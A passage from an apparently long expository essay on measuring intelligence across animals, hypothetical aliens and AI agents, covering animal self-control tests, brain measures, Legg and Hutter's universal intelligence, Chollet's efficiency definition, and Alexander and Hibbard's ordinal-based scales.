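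The A-not-B task has worse problems. Each animal had only one test trial, and a third container, in the middle, never held food. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that the animals had no habit of searching the middle container, so searching there wasn't a failure to resist one. They also cite an experiment in which New Caledonian crows did much better after training to follow human hands. A later reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, finds that only monkeys and apes scored reliably above the 33.3% expected from random choice among three containers. The other groups scored close to chance, and one trial per animal gives little basis for ranking them.

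Researchers disagree even about the term "self-control". *The comparative science of "self-control"* objects that the 2014 conclusion doesn't provide insight into how self-control evolved. Many researchers reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a better one later, whereas an animal in the transparent cylinder task only has to hold back a movement. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers on such tests and found that the common ones often lack validity (they may not measure what researchers intend) and reliability (they may not give consistent results). The cylinder task and its variants were the most common.

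### Brains as a substitute for tests

If a physical measurement could predict intelligence, researchers could compare species without behavioural tests, such as getting an elephant to search a container. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) identifies two long-standing problems with this approach. Researchers disagree about how to measure brain size, and they need a sound way to compare cognitive abilities before they can check any measure against them. The second problem seems more serious, because a brain measure can only be as good as the tests used to validate it.

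The 2014 study shows how much the choice of measure matters. MacLean and colleagues tested absolute brain volume and the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. The quotient accounted for 33% of the differences in average scores across all species, but for less than 1% among non-primates. An elephant's brain is far larger than a crow's, but a crow's is large for a bird of its size, so different measures can rank the two differently.

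Neuron counts might be a better measure than brain size, since animals with brains of the same size can have very different numbers of neurons. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that these numbers could explain why crows perform as well as apes, but at the time they lacked the bird neuron counts to check this. Neuronal density alone isn't enough to judge intelligence. Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* mentions that shrews aren't especially clever despite having some of the highest neuronal densities among mammals, and that cuttlefish rely on neurons in their arms to solve complex problems. Anyone counting neurons would have to decide which ones matter based on how each species' nervous system works.

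### One general ability or many

A single ranking makes most sense if animals that do well on one task also do well on others. This could be true of individuals within a species, as it is of people, or of whole species compared with each other, and the two are easy to confuse.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, reports that one general factor explains about 40% of the variation in scores among people, and between 30% and 60% among members of the same species in several animal studies. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report such a pattern in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. A 2017 review by Judith Burkart and colleagues also argued that other animals have general intelligence.

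In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) are more doubtful. They combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of only 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). On average, an animal's score on one task only weakly predicts its score on another.

The two findings sound incompatible, but some arithmetic reconciles them. If k tasks all correlate with each other at r, the largest general factor explains this share of the variation:

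share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and r = 0.185, the general factor explains 35% of the variation in scores, which is within the range that animal studies report. With ten tasks, it explains 27%. Even five unrelated tasks give 20%, because the factor can always account for at least one task's worth of variation. A general factor that explains a third of the variation across a few tasks is therefore compatible with very weak links between them. According to the bird study, a factor can also appear because every task relies on the same narrow process, such as learning associations.

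Most of the evidence for comparing species comes from primates. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues pooled published laboratory studies of primates and found that some groups tended to do better than others across different kinds of task. MacLean and colleagues found that primates with high scores on their two tests also had more reports of tool use, innovation and deception in the wild. This is reasonable evidence for a rough ranking of primates, but we can't use it to rank an octopus, whose body and senses would need different tests.

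### Would intelligence be general elsewhere?

How much we could infer about minds from another planet also depends on whether intelligence is one general ability or a set of separate skills that evolved for separate problems. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum considers both possibilities in an extract from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) published by Literary Hub. In the first case, intelligent aliens should be intelligent in much the way we are. In the second, their minds might be so different from ours that neither side would recognise the other as intelligent.

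Kershenbaum thinks this is almost certainly a false choice. He expects every intelligent animal, here or elsewhere, to learn which actions lead to which outcomes, because the ability is useful and widespread on Earth. Dogs learn to sit for food, and researchers have trained bees to move a ball into a goal for sugar. But he doesn't think this shared ability explains everything. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both make tools, although their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and most of its other descendants show nothing similar. They must have evolved this intelligence separately, and he expects evolution on other planets to produce problem-solvers too.

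Kershenbaum's view overlaps with Macphail's, since both regard learning by association as common to very different animals. Unlike Macphail, Kershenbaum believes further abilities evolved on top of it in some lineages. His inference to other planets is plausible, but all his examples descend from one origin of life, and crows and chimpanzees also inherited nerve cells and much else from their common ancestor. Dornhaus's *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* similarly argues that complex aliens may be good at solving problems, using tools and predicting each other, though she doesn't expect this to amount to human-like intelligence.

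### Herzing's profiles

The dolphin researcher Denise Herzing proposed describing non-human minds without ranking them. In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (Herzing, 2014), she introduced COMPLEX, a profile with five dimensions. Experts scored dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines on each of four attributes per dimension, with up to 10 points per attribute and 40 per dimension.

| Dimension | Attributes | High scores | Low scores |
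|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalisation quotient and other physical measures | Brain-to-body ratio, neural density, specialised structures, folding | Octopuses, machines | Bees |
| Communication signals | Senses used, natural repertoire, information content, symbols or synchrony | Octopuses, bees, machines | |
| Individual complexity | Personality, role of the individual, leadership, flexibility of roles | | Octopuses, bees |
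| Social complexity | Group living, alliances, variety of networks, social learning | Bees, microbes, machines | Octopuses |
| Interspecies interaction | Natural interactions, altruism towards other species, sensory gap to humans, ability to adapt to human culture | Microbes | Octopuses, bees |

Dolphins scored medium to high on all five dimensions. Gizmodo's *A New Scientific Model that Defines Alien Intelligence* lists Herzing's descriptions of the resulting shapes under names such as "The Party Animal" and "The Loner", which is brainy and communicative but not social.

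The profile shows differences that a total would hide. An octopus and a bee could have similar totals, even though the octopus scored high on physical measures and low on social complexity, and the bee did the reverse. But the scores are opinions, and a 7 for a dolphin's social learning may not mean the same as a 7 for a microbe's. Herzing thanks only seven people for help with the scoring and calls for more experts and larger datasets. The experts weren't sure how to "equate" brains across species, or whether a visual mirror test suits dolphins, which rely heavily on sound.

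Several dimensions of Herzing's profile describe an organism's way of life more than its intelligence. Microbes score points for living in networks and interacting with other species, whether or not they can solve a new problem. Humans also remain a reference point, since two of the attributes concern an organism's relation to people. Herzing concedes that her criteria don't necessarily minimise human bias, but says they make language and cognition less dominant. Her profile would be more useful for deciding how to approach an unknown organism than for judging how intelligent it is.

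A very different proposal uses a single ratio that one might estimate from a distance. In Scientific American's *The Information of Intelligence*, the astronomer Caleb Scharf suggests comparing the information in a species' genes with the lasting information it produces outside them, such as Shakespeare's plays. By his figures, 7.5 billion people each carry 3.2 billion base pairs of DNA and together produce 2.5 quintillion bytes of data a day. At two bits per base pair, all those genomes hold about 6 quintillion bytes, which is less than two and a half days of data production. But much of that data may be trivial or short-lived. The ratio has also grown enormously since the first cave paintings without a comparable change in the human brain, so it seems to measure a species' accumulated culture and technology.

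### Would a detectable civilisation be older than ours?

Researchers who search for alien signals often argue that any civilisation they find will probably be far older than ours. People have had radio for little more than a century, and a civilisation without radio can't send us a radio signal. Those we can detect this way must therefore be at least about as technologically advanced as we are. Because the galaxy is billions of years old, many could have reached that stage very long before we did.

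The argument can be made exact. Suppose civilisations become detectable at a steady rate and each remains so for a time L, which may differ between them. At any moment, the share that have been detectable for less than a time T is

E[min(L, T)] / E[L]

where E stands for the average over all civilisations that ever become detectable. Suppose 99 out of 100 last 200 years and the remaining one lasts a million. The average lifetime is then 10,198 years, and only about 1% of the civilisations detectable at a given moment are less than a century old. The rare survivor dominates because it is around to be found for so long. If every civilisation lasts just 200 years, half of those detectable are less than a century old, and the conclusion fails.

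So the argument depends on at least a few civilisations not only surviving but remaining detectable for a very long time. An old civilisation might stop leaking radio waves into space. The argument also assumes that civilisations arise at a steady rate. If conditions in the galaxy became suitable only recently, there would be few old civilisations to find. But older civilisations might build more powerful transmitters, which would strengthen the argument by making them easier to detect.

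Even if all this holds, it establishes only a civilisation's age, not how intelligent its members are. A million years of technology would probably let a civilisation do things that we can't, but its members might individually be no better than people at solving a new problem. Engineers today can build far better radios than engineers could a century ago because they inherited a century of other people's work.

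## Measures of intelligence defined for any agent

An IQ score is relative to a human population, and most animal tests suit only a few species. Some researchers have tried to avoid both limits by defining intelligence mathematically for anything that can act and receive feedback. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part into mathematics.

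### The sum over environments

The *agent* is whatever takes the test. Formally, it is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and it could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. At each step it returns an observation and a number called the *reward*, which is like a treat from an animal trainer.

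In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing "one" wins half the time, while "none" and "two" each win a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent will notice this after enough tosses.

Comparing agents also requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 at every step, while another averages 0.2 for 80 steps as it explores and then earns 1 at every step. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 steps, but the second leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to fix one weighting for every task, so they allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, however long the agent plays. Each environment then determines how much early rewards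 count. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The complexity K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which gives the score

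Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate.

The reason for favouring simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, these weights would need another justification.

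The measure ranks some familiar kinds of program in a sensible order. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude learning program, which records the reward from each action and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it gains some reward in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, scores highest. It considers every possible environment, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't place people on the scale, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

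Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, claim that no other test can handle such an enormous range. The measure does cover everything from random behaviour to AIXI, but the scores crowd together near the top. Suppose there is one environment at each complexity 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent that earns the full reward up to complexity n, and nothing beyond it, scores 1 − 2^(−n). This is about 0.999 for n = 10 and 0.999999 for n = 20, so an improvement from n = 20 to n = 1,000 adds less than a millionth. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same objection to the full measure: almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but the others almost completely determine the score. (Whether any single real number could do better is a separate dispute.)

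### The choice of reference machine

Different computers need programs of different lengths to describe the same environment, much as a task that takes one command in one programming language may take ten lines in another. The choice of reference machine therefore affects the weights. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, while agent B earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the other two.

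| | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| Environment 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 |
| Resulting scores | | | A 0.5, B 0.375 | A 0.125, B 0.75 |

A is more intelligent than B on the first machine and far less intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

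Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the machine, but that a theorem limits the difference. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits. That constant can still change the weights substantially. A change of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking above, and a change of ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

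Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the constant does little harm in pure prediction. If a program generates the sequence, switching machines adds only a limited number of wrong predictions, which hardly matter when the sequence is long. But an agent that acts may never recover from its first mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore concludes that no such theorem can protect AIXI from a bad choice of machine.

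Bill Hibbard showed in 2009 that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. For example, a machine could run one particular environment if its program is the single digit 1, and run any other program only if 20 zeros come before it. The machine is still universal, but that environment has a weight of one half, and all the other programs together contribute less than a millionth.

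Leike and Hutter applied the same idea to AIXI. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If the machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. They also prove that any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

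One could reply that these machines are contrived. In 2006 Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, and they suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments, but perhaps a lot for agents simpler than the machine itself. That is plausible, but awkward for a scale meant to include very weak minds.

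The reply also needs an account of which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how long a program each machine needs to simulate the others, but the probability distribution he sought doesn't exist. Another proposal is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard. Requiring a short translation program in only one direction also does little to exclude rigged machines. One of theirs needs at most ten extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine, yet AIXI running on it obeys an arbitrary rule as long as it expects doing so to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

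Hibbard's remedy was to leave out all environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that excluding simple environments makes it harder to evaluate subjects with little intelligence.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one did, it would rank higher whatever weights the environments were given. But for any agent, one can construct environments that reward exactly its own behaviour and punish a rival for acting differently. Any ranking therefore depends on someone's judgement about which environments matter more, though the mathematics usefully makes that judgement explicit.

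### From a definition to a test

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score. Finding an environment's complexity K requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter said they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that the measure is computable only in the limit, so building a test from it isn't straightforward.

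A common substitute for K is Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30. Slow programs therefore no longer count as simple, and a search for the lowest-scoring program can stop once every remaining candidate would take too long to score lower than the best one found.

Hernández-Orallo had used Kt in an earlier test, the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j (followed by m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (followed by g) has a complexity of 12. These difficulties are calculated, rather than based on how many people fail. People's C-test results correlated strongly with their scores on an IQ test. But Sanghi and Dowe's program then showed that specialised software could do well on questions of this type, so a universal test would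 have to measure more than the ability to continue a series.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, in which the subject acts in an environment to earn rewards. They wanted it to work for subjects of any ability and any speed. They also wanted the tester to be able to stop at any moment and have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which would improve with more time.

Drawing environments at random with Legg and Hutter's weights wouldn't achieve this, because the simplest ones would come up repeatedly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight. Complex environments also aren't necessarily difficult. An environment might have a complicated region that the subject can reach only by one particular sequence of ten moves. If there are two options at each move, a subject choosing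 at random will miss that region 1,023 times out of 1,024 and find the environment easy.

They therefore accept only environments in which the subject can still affect its rewards, whatever it has done before, although its mistakes may do lasting damage. This excludes the permanent traps that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI, but choosing which environments to exclude is also a decision about what to measure.

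The test begins with very simple environments. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that it then adapts the complexity of the environments and the speed of interaction to the subject's performance. The result combines the levels of complexity and speed the subject reaches, rather than averaging over all environments. A tester who knows nothing about the subject can therefore start the same way with a snail or a fast program. Under the item response model, tasks matched to the subject's ability are also the most informative. But the adaptive test still depends on a reference machine, because the tester needs one to determine which environments are complex.

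### The 2011 trial

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified test of this kind to 20 people and a program. Unlike the original proposal, the test didn't adapt to the subject. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. The program used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated reward for each action in each situation.

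Each person and the program faced the same seven exercises, set in spaces of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The subject didn't know which character was which, and had to work out where to move to collect the positive rewards. The exercises ranged from 20 steps in the smallest space to 80 in the largest, with 350 steps in all. People saw coloured squares with neutral symbols, because a symbol like a skull and crossbones would have identified Evil, while the program received a description of what was in each cell.

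Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random movement would score 0 on average. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, which wasn't a statistically significant difference (P = 0.506). Because so few people took part, the reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for either side. Both did worse on more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning.

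Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought that the test probably wasn't general enough, rather than concluding that Q-learning was as intelligent as people from a university department. They mainly blamed how the test selected environments, which favoured simple patterns and prevented rich interaction. They wanted environments that gave more weight to social abilities and to building on earlier knowledge. They also acknowledged that most of their simplifications favoured Q-learning. For instance, they had tried 400 combinations of its two settings, with 1,000 sessions for each, and kept the best one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly".

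Insa Cabrera's thesis suggests that the scores were also similar because the tests were short. In one eight-cell space, a simple rule that knew which character was Good, and followed it whenever possible, earned nearly 0.5 per step. Q-learning overtook this rule only slowly and reached about 0.625 over 10,000 steps. With at most 80 steps per space, neither the people nor the program had much time to show what they could learn. Insa Cabrera also found that Q-learning did worse when other agents shared the space, because their positions enlarged its table but were of little use. A social version of the test might therefore have separated people from Q-learning more clearly.

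The researchers rejected the test largely because its result looked wrong. This was reasonable, since they had excellent independent evidence that people can do far more than Q-learning. But their final check on a universal test was an ordinary judgement about people and Q-learning, both of which they already knew well, and nobody could judge an extraterrestrial that way.

### Efficiency and prediction

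A tester can use reward-based tests without knowing how a subject works, but must find a reward the subject wants. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a chimpanzee that gets a banana for pressing the button that matches a ball's position. A chimpanzee that isn't hungry might score as badly as one that hasn't understood the task. This is another case of Macphail's problem of contextual variables.

François Chollet, who created the puzzles from which ARC-AGI-3 descends, raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system can perform a task well because its designers built in the solution or because it has practised a great deal. Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

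generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to the score, which is an average over a stated range of tasks. Priors are what the system knew before it began learning the task, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 100 games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent.

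Chollet's definition handles some cases better than Legg and Hutter's. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising AIXI's early moves, if later rewards count for little. Such an agent would score low under Chollet's definition because its knowledge was built in. His definition would also take into account the long search for Q-learning's settings before the 2011 trial.

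Chollet's measure is hard to apply because the tester must know what the subject already knew. A language model's developer may not publish its training data, and nobody has a complete record of what a person has learned or inherited. Chollet's formal version also measures information by program length, so it has the same problems of computing K and choosing a machine. He designed the original ARC puzzles to control for prior knowledge by requiring only basic ideas such as objects and counting. He deliberately uses human abilities as his frame of reference, which makes sense for building human-like AI but makes his approach less suitable for a scale that also includes crows.

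Gamez thinks goals and rewards cause serious problems for universal measures, so he bases his measure, P, on how well a system predicts what will happen in its environment. He has tried out the approach on an agent in a maze. He claims that P is a ratio scale, on which "twice as intelligent" would make sense. It has a natural zero, since a system might predict nothing correctly. But any such measure needs a rule for what counts as one prediction. Suppose a crow correctly predicts 100 movements of another bird, and a program correctly predicts 200 chess moves. If the tester counts the start and end of each movement separately, the crow also has 200 correct predictions, and the program no longer scores twice as high. So the ratio depends on the counting rule, much as a Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of machine.

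To use P, a tester has to find out what the subject predicts. This is easy with a language model that gives a probability for each possible next word. With a crow, the tester would have to infer its expectations from its behaviour, such as where it searches for hidden food. A crow that searches in the wrong place may have predicted correctly but failed to act on the prediction.

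## Whether one number can cover every level of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure, the 2011 trial and Gamez's P all express intelligence as a real number, a point on a continuous line. Samuel Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that this may be the wrong kind of number. He mainly criticized the use of real-number rewards in training AI, but his argument applies to any scale.

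### The Archimedean argument

Alexander starts with the relation "significantly less than". The tester only has to say whether one mind is significantly less intelligent than another, not how far apart they are.

A measure gives each mind a real number. Alexander calls the measure accurate if there is a fixed positive number r such that one mind is significantly less intelligent than another exactly when its score is lower by at least r. On a scale like IQ, r might be 5 points. The tester can make r as small as they like, but it must be the same everywhere on the scale.

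Now suppose there is an endless series of minds, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another mind, Y, that is significantly more intelligent than all of them. Then no accurate measure exists. For example, let r = 5 and let the series start at a score of 100. The next mind scores at least 105, and after k steps the score is at least 100 + 5k. Suppose Y scores 1,000. After 180 steps the series has reached at least 1,000, so that mind can't be significantly below Y. Raising Y's score or shrinking r only postpones the contradiction, because equal steps eventually pass any real number (the Archimedean property).

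The running times of computer programs are an example of such a structure. Suppose a series of programs take n, n², n³ and so on steps to process an input of length n, and another program takes 2^n. Each program in the series is significantly slower than the one before, meaning that the ratio between their running times grows without limit. The 2^n program is significantly slower than all of them. It overtakes n³ for good at n = 10 (1,024 steps against 1,000), n^10 at n = 59, and n^100 at about n = 1,000. No accurate measure can assign real numbers to all these running times.

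Whether minds form such a structure is uncertain. Alexander lists intelligence among his speculative examples, alongside musical beauty, and says only that the premise is plausible. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he imagined a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, add that the premise isn't obviously false.

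That is weak support, since the premise isn't obviously true either. The master agent could keep improving its sub-agents forever by closing half the remaining gap each time, but the later improvements would soon be negligible. To settle the question, someone would have to define a significant difference between minds without already relying on a scale.

### What a real-number scale can still do

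The theorem requires an endless series, so it doesn't apply to a finite set, such as every animal species and every AI system ever built. For example, scores of 1 to 50 for the running times n to n^50, and 51 for 2^n, form an accurate measure with r = 1. If someone adds n^51 to n^1000, the score of 2^n must rise to at least 1,001, although that program hasn't changed. A tester who fixed the top score in advance would run out of scores below it. A finite set can therefore always have such a scale, but the scale may need revising when new members are added.

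The mathematics behind this dates from 1956, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders, which describe comparisons in which people don't notice small differences. Every semiorder on a finite set has a real-number scale with a constant threshold, like Alexander's r. For infinite sets, *Debreu's open gap lemma for semiorders* (2020) gives two conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for such a scale to exist. One of them, regularity, rules out endless series that stay below or above some member of the set, and *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) says it is well known that this condition is necessary. An endless series of ever simpler minds that all remained above some still simpler one would therefore cause the same problem as Alexander's rising series.

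If the tester gives up equal steps, real numbers can still preserve the order of any countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a single list, as all computer programs can. In Stevens's terms, this is an ordinal scale. For example, n^i could score i/(i + 1) and 2^n could score 1. Then n scores 0.5 and n² scores 0.667, but n^100 and n^101 score 0.9901 and 0.9902. Alexander points out that the scores in such a series must always bunch together like this, so even tiny measurement errors eventually exceed the differences between scores.

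He also suggests that his argument might supply the concrete flaw that Legg and Hutter had challenged their critics to find. But their scores crowd together near the top whether or not some mind is better than every one in the series. The crowding matters only to someone who wants equal steps between scores, and it doesn't show that Legg and Hutter's measure puts any two agents in the wrong order.

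Another option is to use more than one number. A tester could give n^i the pair (0, i) and 2^n the pair (1, 0), and compare the first entries before the second. The steps within the series then stay equal, and 2^n still ranks above every n^i. Alexander considers a more general version, in which some numbers can be infinitely larger than others. It handles many such jumps, but it fails if there is an endless series of infinite jumps and something above them all.

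### Hibbard's prediction game

Bill Hibbard had already proposed a measure with no fixed top score for practical purposes. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), he objects that Legg and Hutter count rewards from the first step, which leaves an agent no time to learn, and that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test uses a finite number of environments and so can't separate agents above some level.

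Hibbard's test is a guessing game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor has *learned* an evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it wins every later round. An evader that alternates between 0 and 1 is easy to learn. A predictor can never learn an evader that simulates it and picks the opposite digit, but the evader needs enough computing time to run the simulation.

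Hibbard therefore sorts evaders by their running time. Level m contains every evader whose number of steps in round k eventually stays below a limit, and the limit rises with each level. A predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns every evader. For weak predictors, Hibbard suggests limits of 1 to 100 steps for the first 100 levels, then k, 2k and so on up to 100k for the next 100.

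For any given level, some predictor can reach it. In round k, the predictor runs the first k possible programs, each for as many steps as the level allows, and copies the output of the first one that matches the evader's choices so far. A wrong program can cause only one mistake, because after that it no longer matches those choices. Only finitely many programs come before the evader's own in the list, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. It uses far more computing time than the evaders it defeats, and an evader with still more time can defeat it in the same way.

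The difference between adjacent levels varies greatly on this scale. Level 100 allows evaders one more step per round than level 99, but level 101 replaces the constant limit of 100 steps with one that keeps growing, so evaders can use more and more of the game's history. Alexander and Hibbard acknowledge that a one-point difference in score is a poor measure of how much more complex the additional evaders are.

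The scale also has a ceiling. Hibbard takes his time limits from the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. Any predictor whose running time stays within such a limit has a finite score. But some predictors learn the evaders at every level, and they all score infinity, however much they differ.

No general procedure can determine which of two predictors has the higher score. Alexander and Hibbard prove this with a predictor that always guesses 1 until some chosen program stops running, then plays like a strong predictor. Its score is high only if the program eventually stops, so comparing scores can require knowing whether a program stops, which is also the obstacle to calculating an environment's complexity K. A tester watching a real game can't be sure of a predictor's score either, because a predictor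 that has won a million rounds might lose every later one.

Hibbard also offers a version for a finite universe, in which predictors and evaders have a limited number of internal states. A predictor's score is then a pair (m, t), meaning that it learns to predict every evader with up to m states and needs t rounds to do so. Among predictors with the same m, the one that learns faster ranks as more intelligent. But there are already about 10^27 ways to specify an evader with ten states, many of them equivalent, so a tester could try only a sample.

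Even a perfect score would cover only one skill. Alexander and Hibbard suggest telling a sufficiently general AI to act as a predictor and using its score as a rough measure of its intelligence. They admit that the AI might be poor at the prediction game but very intelligent at other things, or the reverse. The game also rewards computing power. Hibbard defends this, arguing that it is useful to know whether an agent succeeds, regardless of the resources it uses.

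### Growth rates in place of levels

Hibbard's main idea is to rate predictors by how fast the running times of their opponents, called evaders, grow. Alexander and Hibbard separate this idea from his particular list of functions. Computer scientists already compare growth rates using big-O notation. A running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some fixed multiple of n². A predictor belongs to the O(n²) class if it learns every evader with such a running time.

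These classes don't form a series of numbered levels. There is no next class above O(n²), because O(n^2.5) lies between O(n²) and O(n³), O(n^2.25) lies between O(n²) and O(n^2.5), and so on. In some pairs of classes, neither is above the other. Suppose limit f allows n steps in even rounds and 2^n in odd rounds, while limit g does the opposite. Neither limit stays below a constant multiple of the other. If predictor P learns every evader within f but not all those within g, and predictor Q does the reverse, there is no good reason to rank either predictor above the other.

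A numerical scale must either hide such cases or leave some minds unranked. Alexander concedes that minds probably don't fall into a single order of true intelligence, and he compares his own measure to IQ, which gives each person a single score despite their different strengths.

Alexander and Hibbard use *ordinals* to score a further mind above every member of Alexander's endless series. Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. One of Alexander and Hibbard's scales, the slow-growing hierarchy, assigns a running-time limit to each ordinal.

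| Ordinal | Limit on the evader's steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| ω | n |
| ω + 1 | n + 1 |
| ω × 2 | 2n |
| ω² | n² |
| ω³ | n³ |
| ω^ω | n^n |

The growth rate of a running time is the first ordinal whose limit eventually exceeds it. For n² this is ω² + 1, and for n³ it is ω³ + 1. For 2^n it is ω^ω, which is above the growth rate of every power of n. So ordinals preserve the structure that the real numbers could not. But 3^n also gets ω^ω, even though it is in a different big-O class from 2^n, and so does every other running time that outgrows all powers of n and eventually falls below n^n.

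On this scale, one level higher means one extra step per round. On another of Alexander and Hibbard's scales, the fast-growing hierarchy, each limit comes from applying the previous one n times. The first limits are n + 1, 2n and n × 2^n, so going up one level soon increases the limit enormously. Alexander and Hibbard consider it an advantage of ordinals that a larger gap between scores reflects a larger difference in intelligence, but this holds only relative to the chosen hierarchy. They note that different choices at the infinite levels can drastically change a hierarchy, so the choice of hierarchy is another convention, like Legg and Hutter's reference machine.

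Both scales stop at the ordinal ε₀, the first one above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and all predictors beyond that point score infinity. The scales can be extended, but this gets increasingly difficult. Ordinals are also awkward for ordinary statistics because the order of addition matters, so there is no ordinary average. For example, ω + 1 is larger than ω, but 1 + ω equals ω.

### Intelligence as knowledge of ordinals

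In the 2019 paper, Alexander used ordinals more directly. He imagined putting an agent in an empty room, where it does nothing except state the truths it knows, forever. Sometimes it states that a particular program is a valid name for an ordinal. A program that stops without printing anything is a name for 0, a program that prints that one is a name for 1, and a program that prints the whole endless series of such programs is a name for ω. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can name this way.

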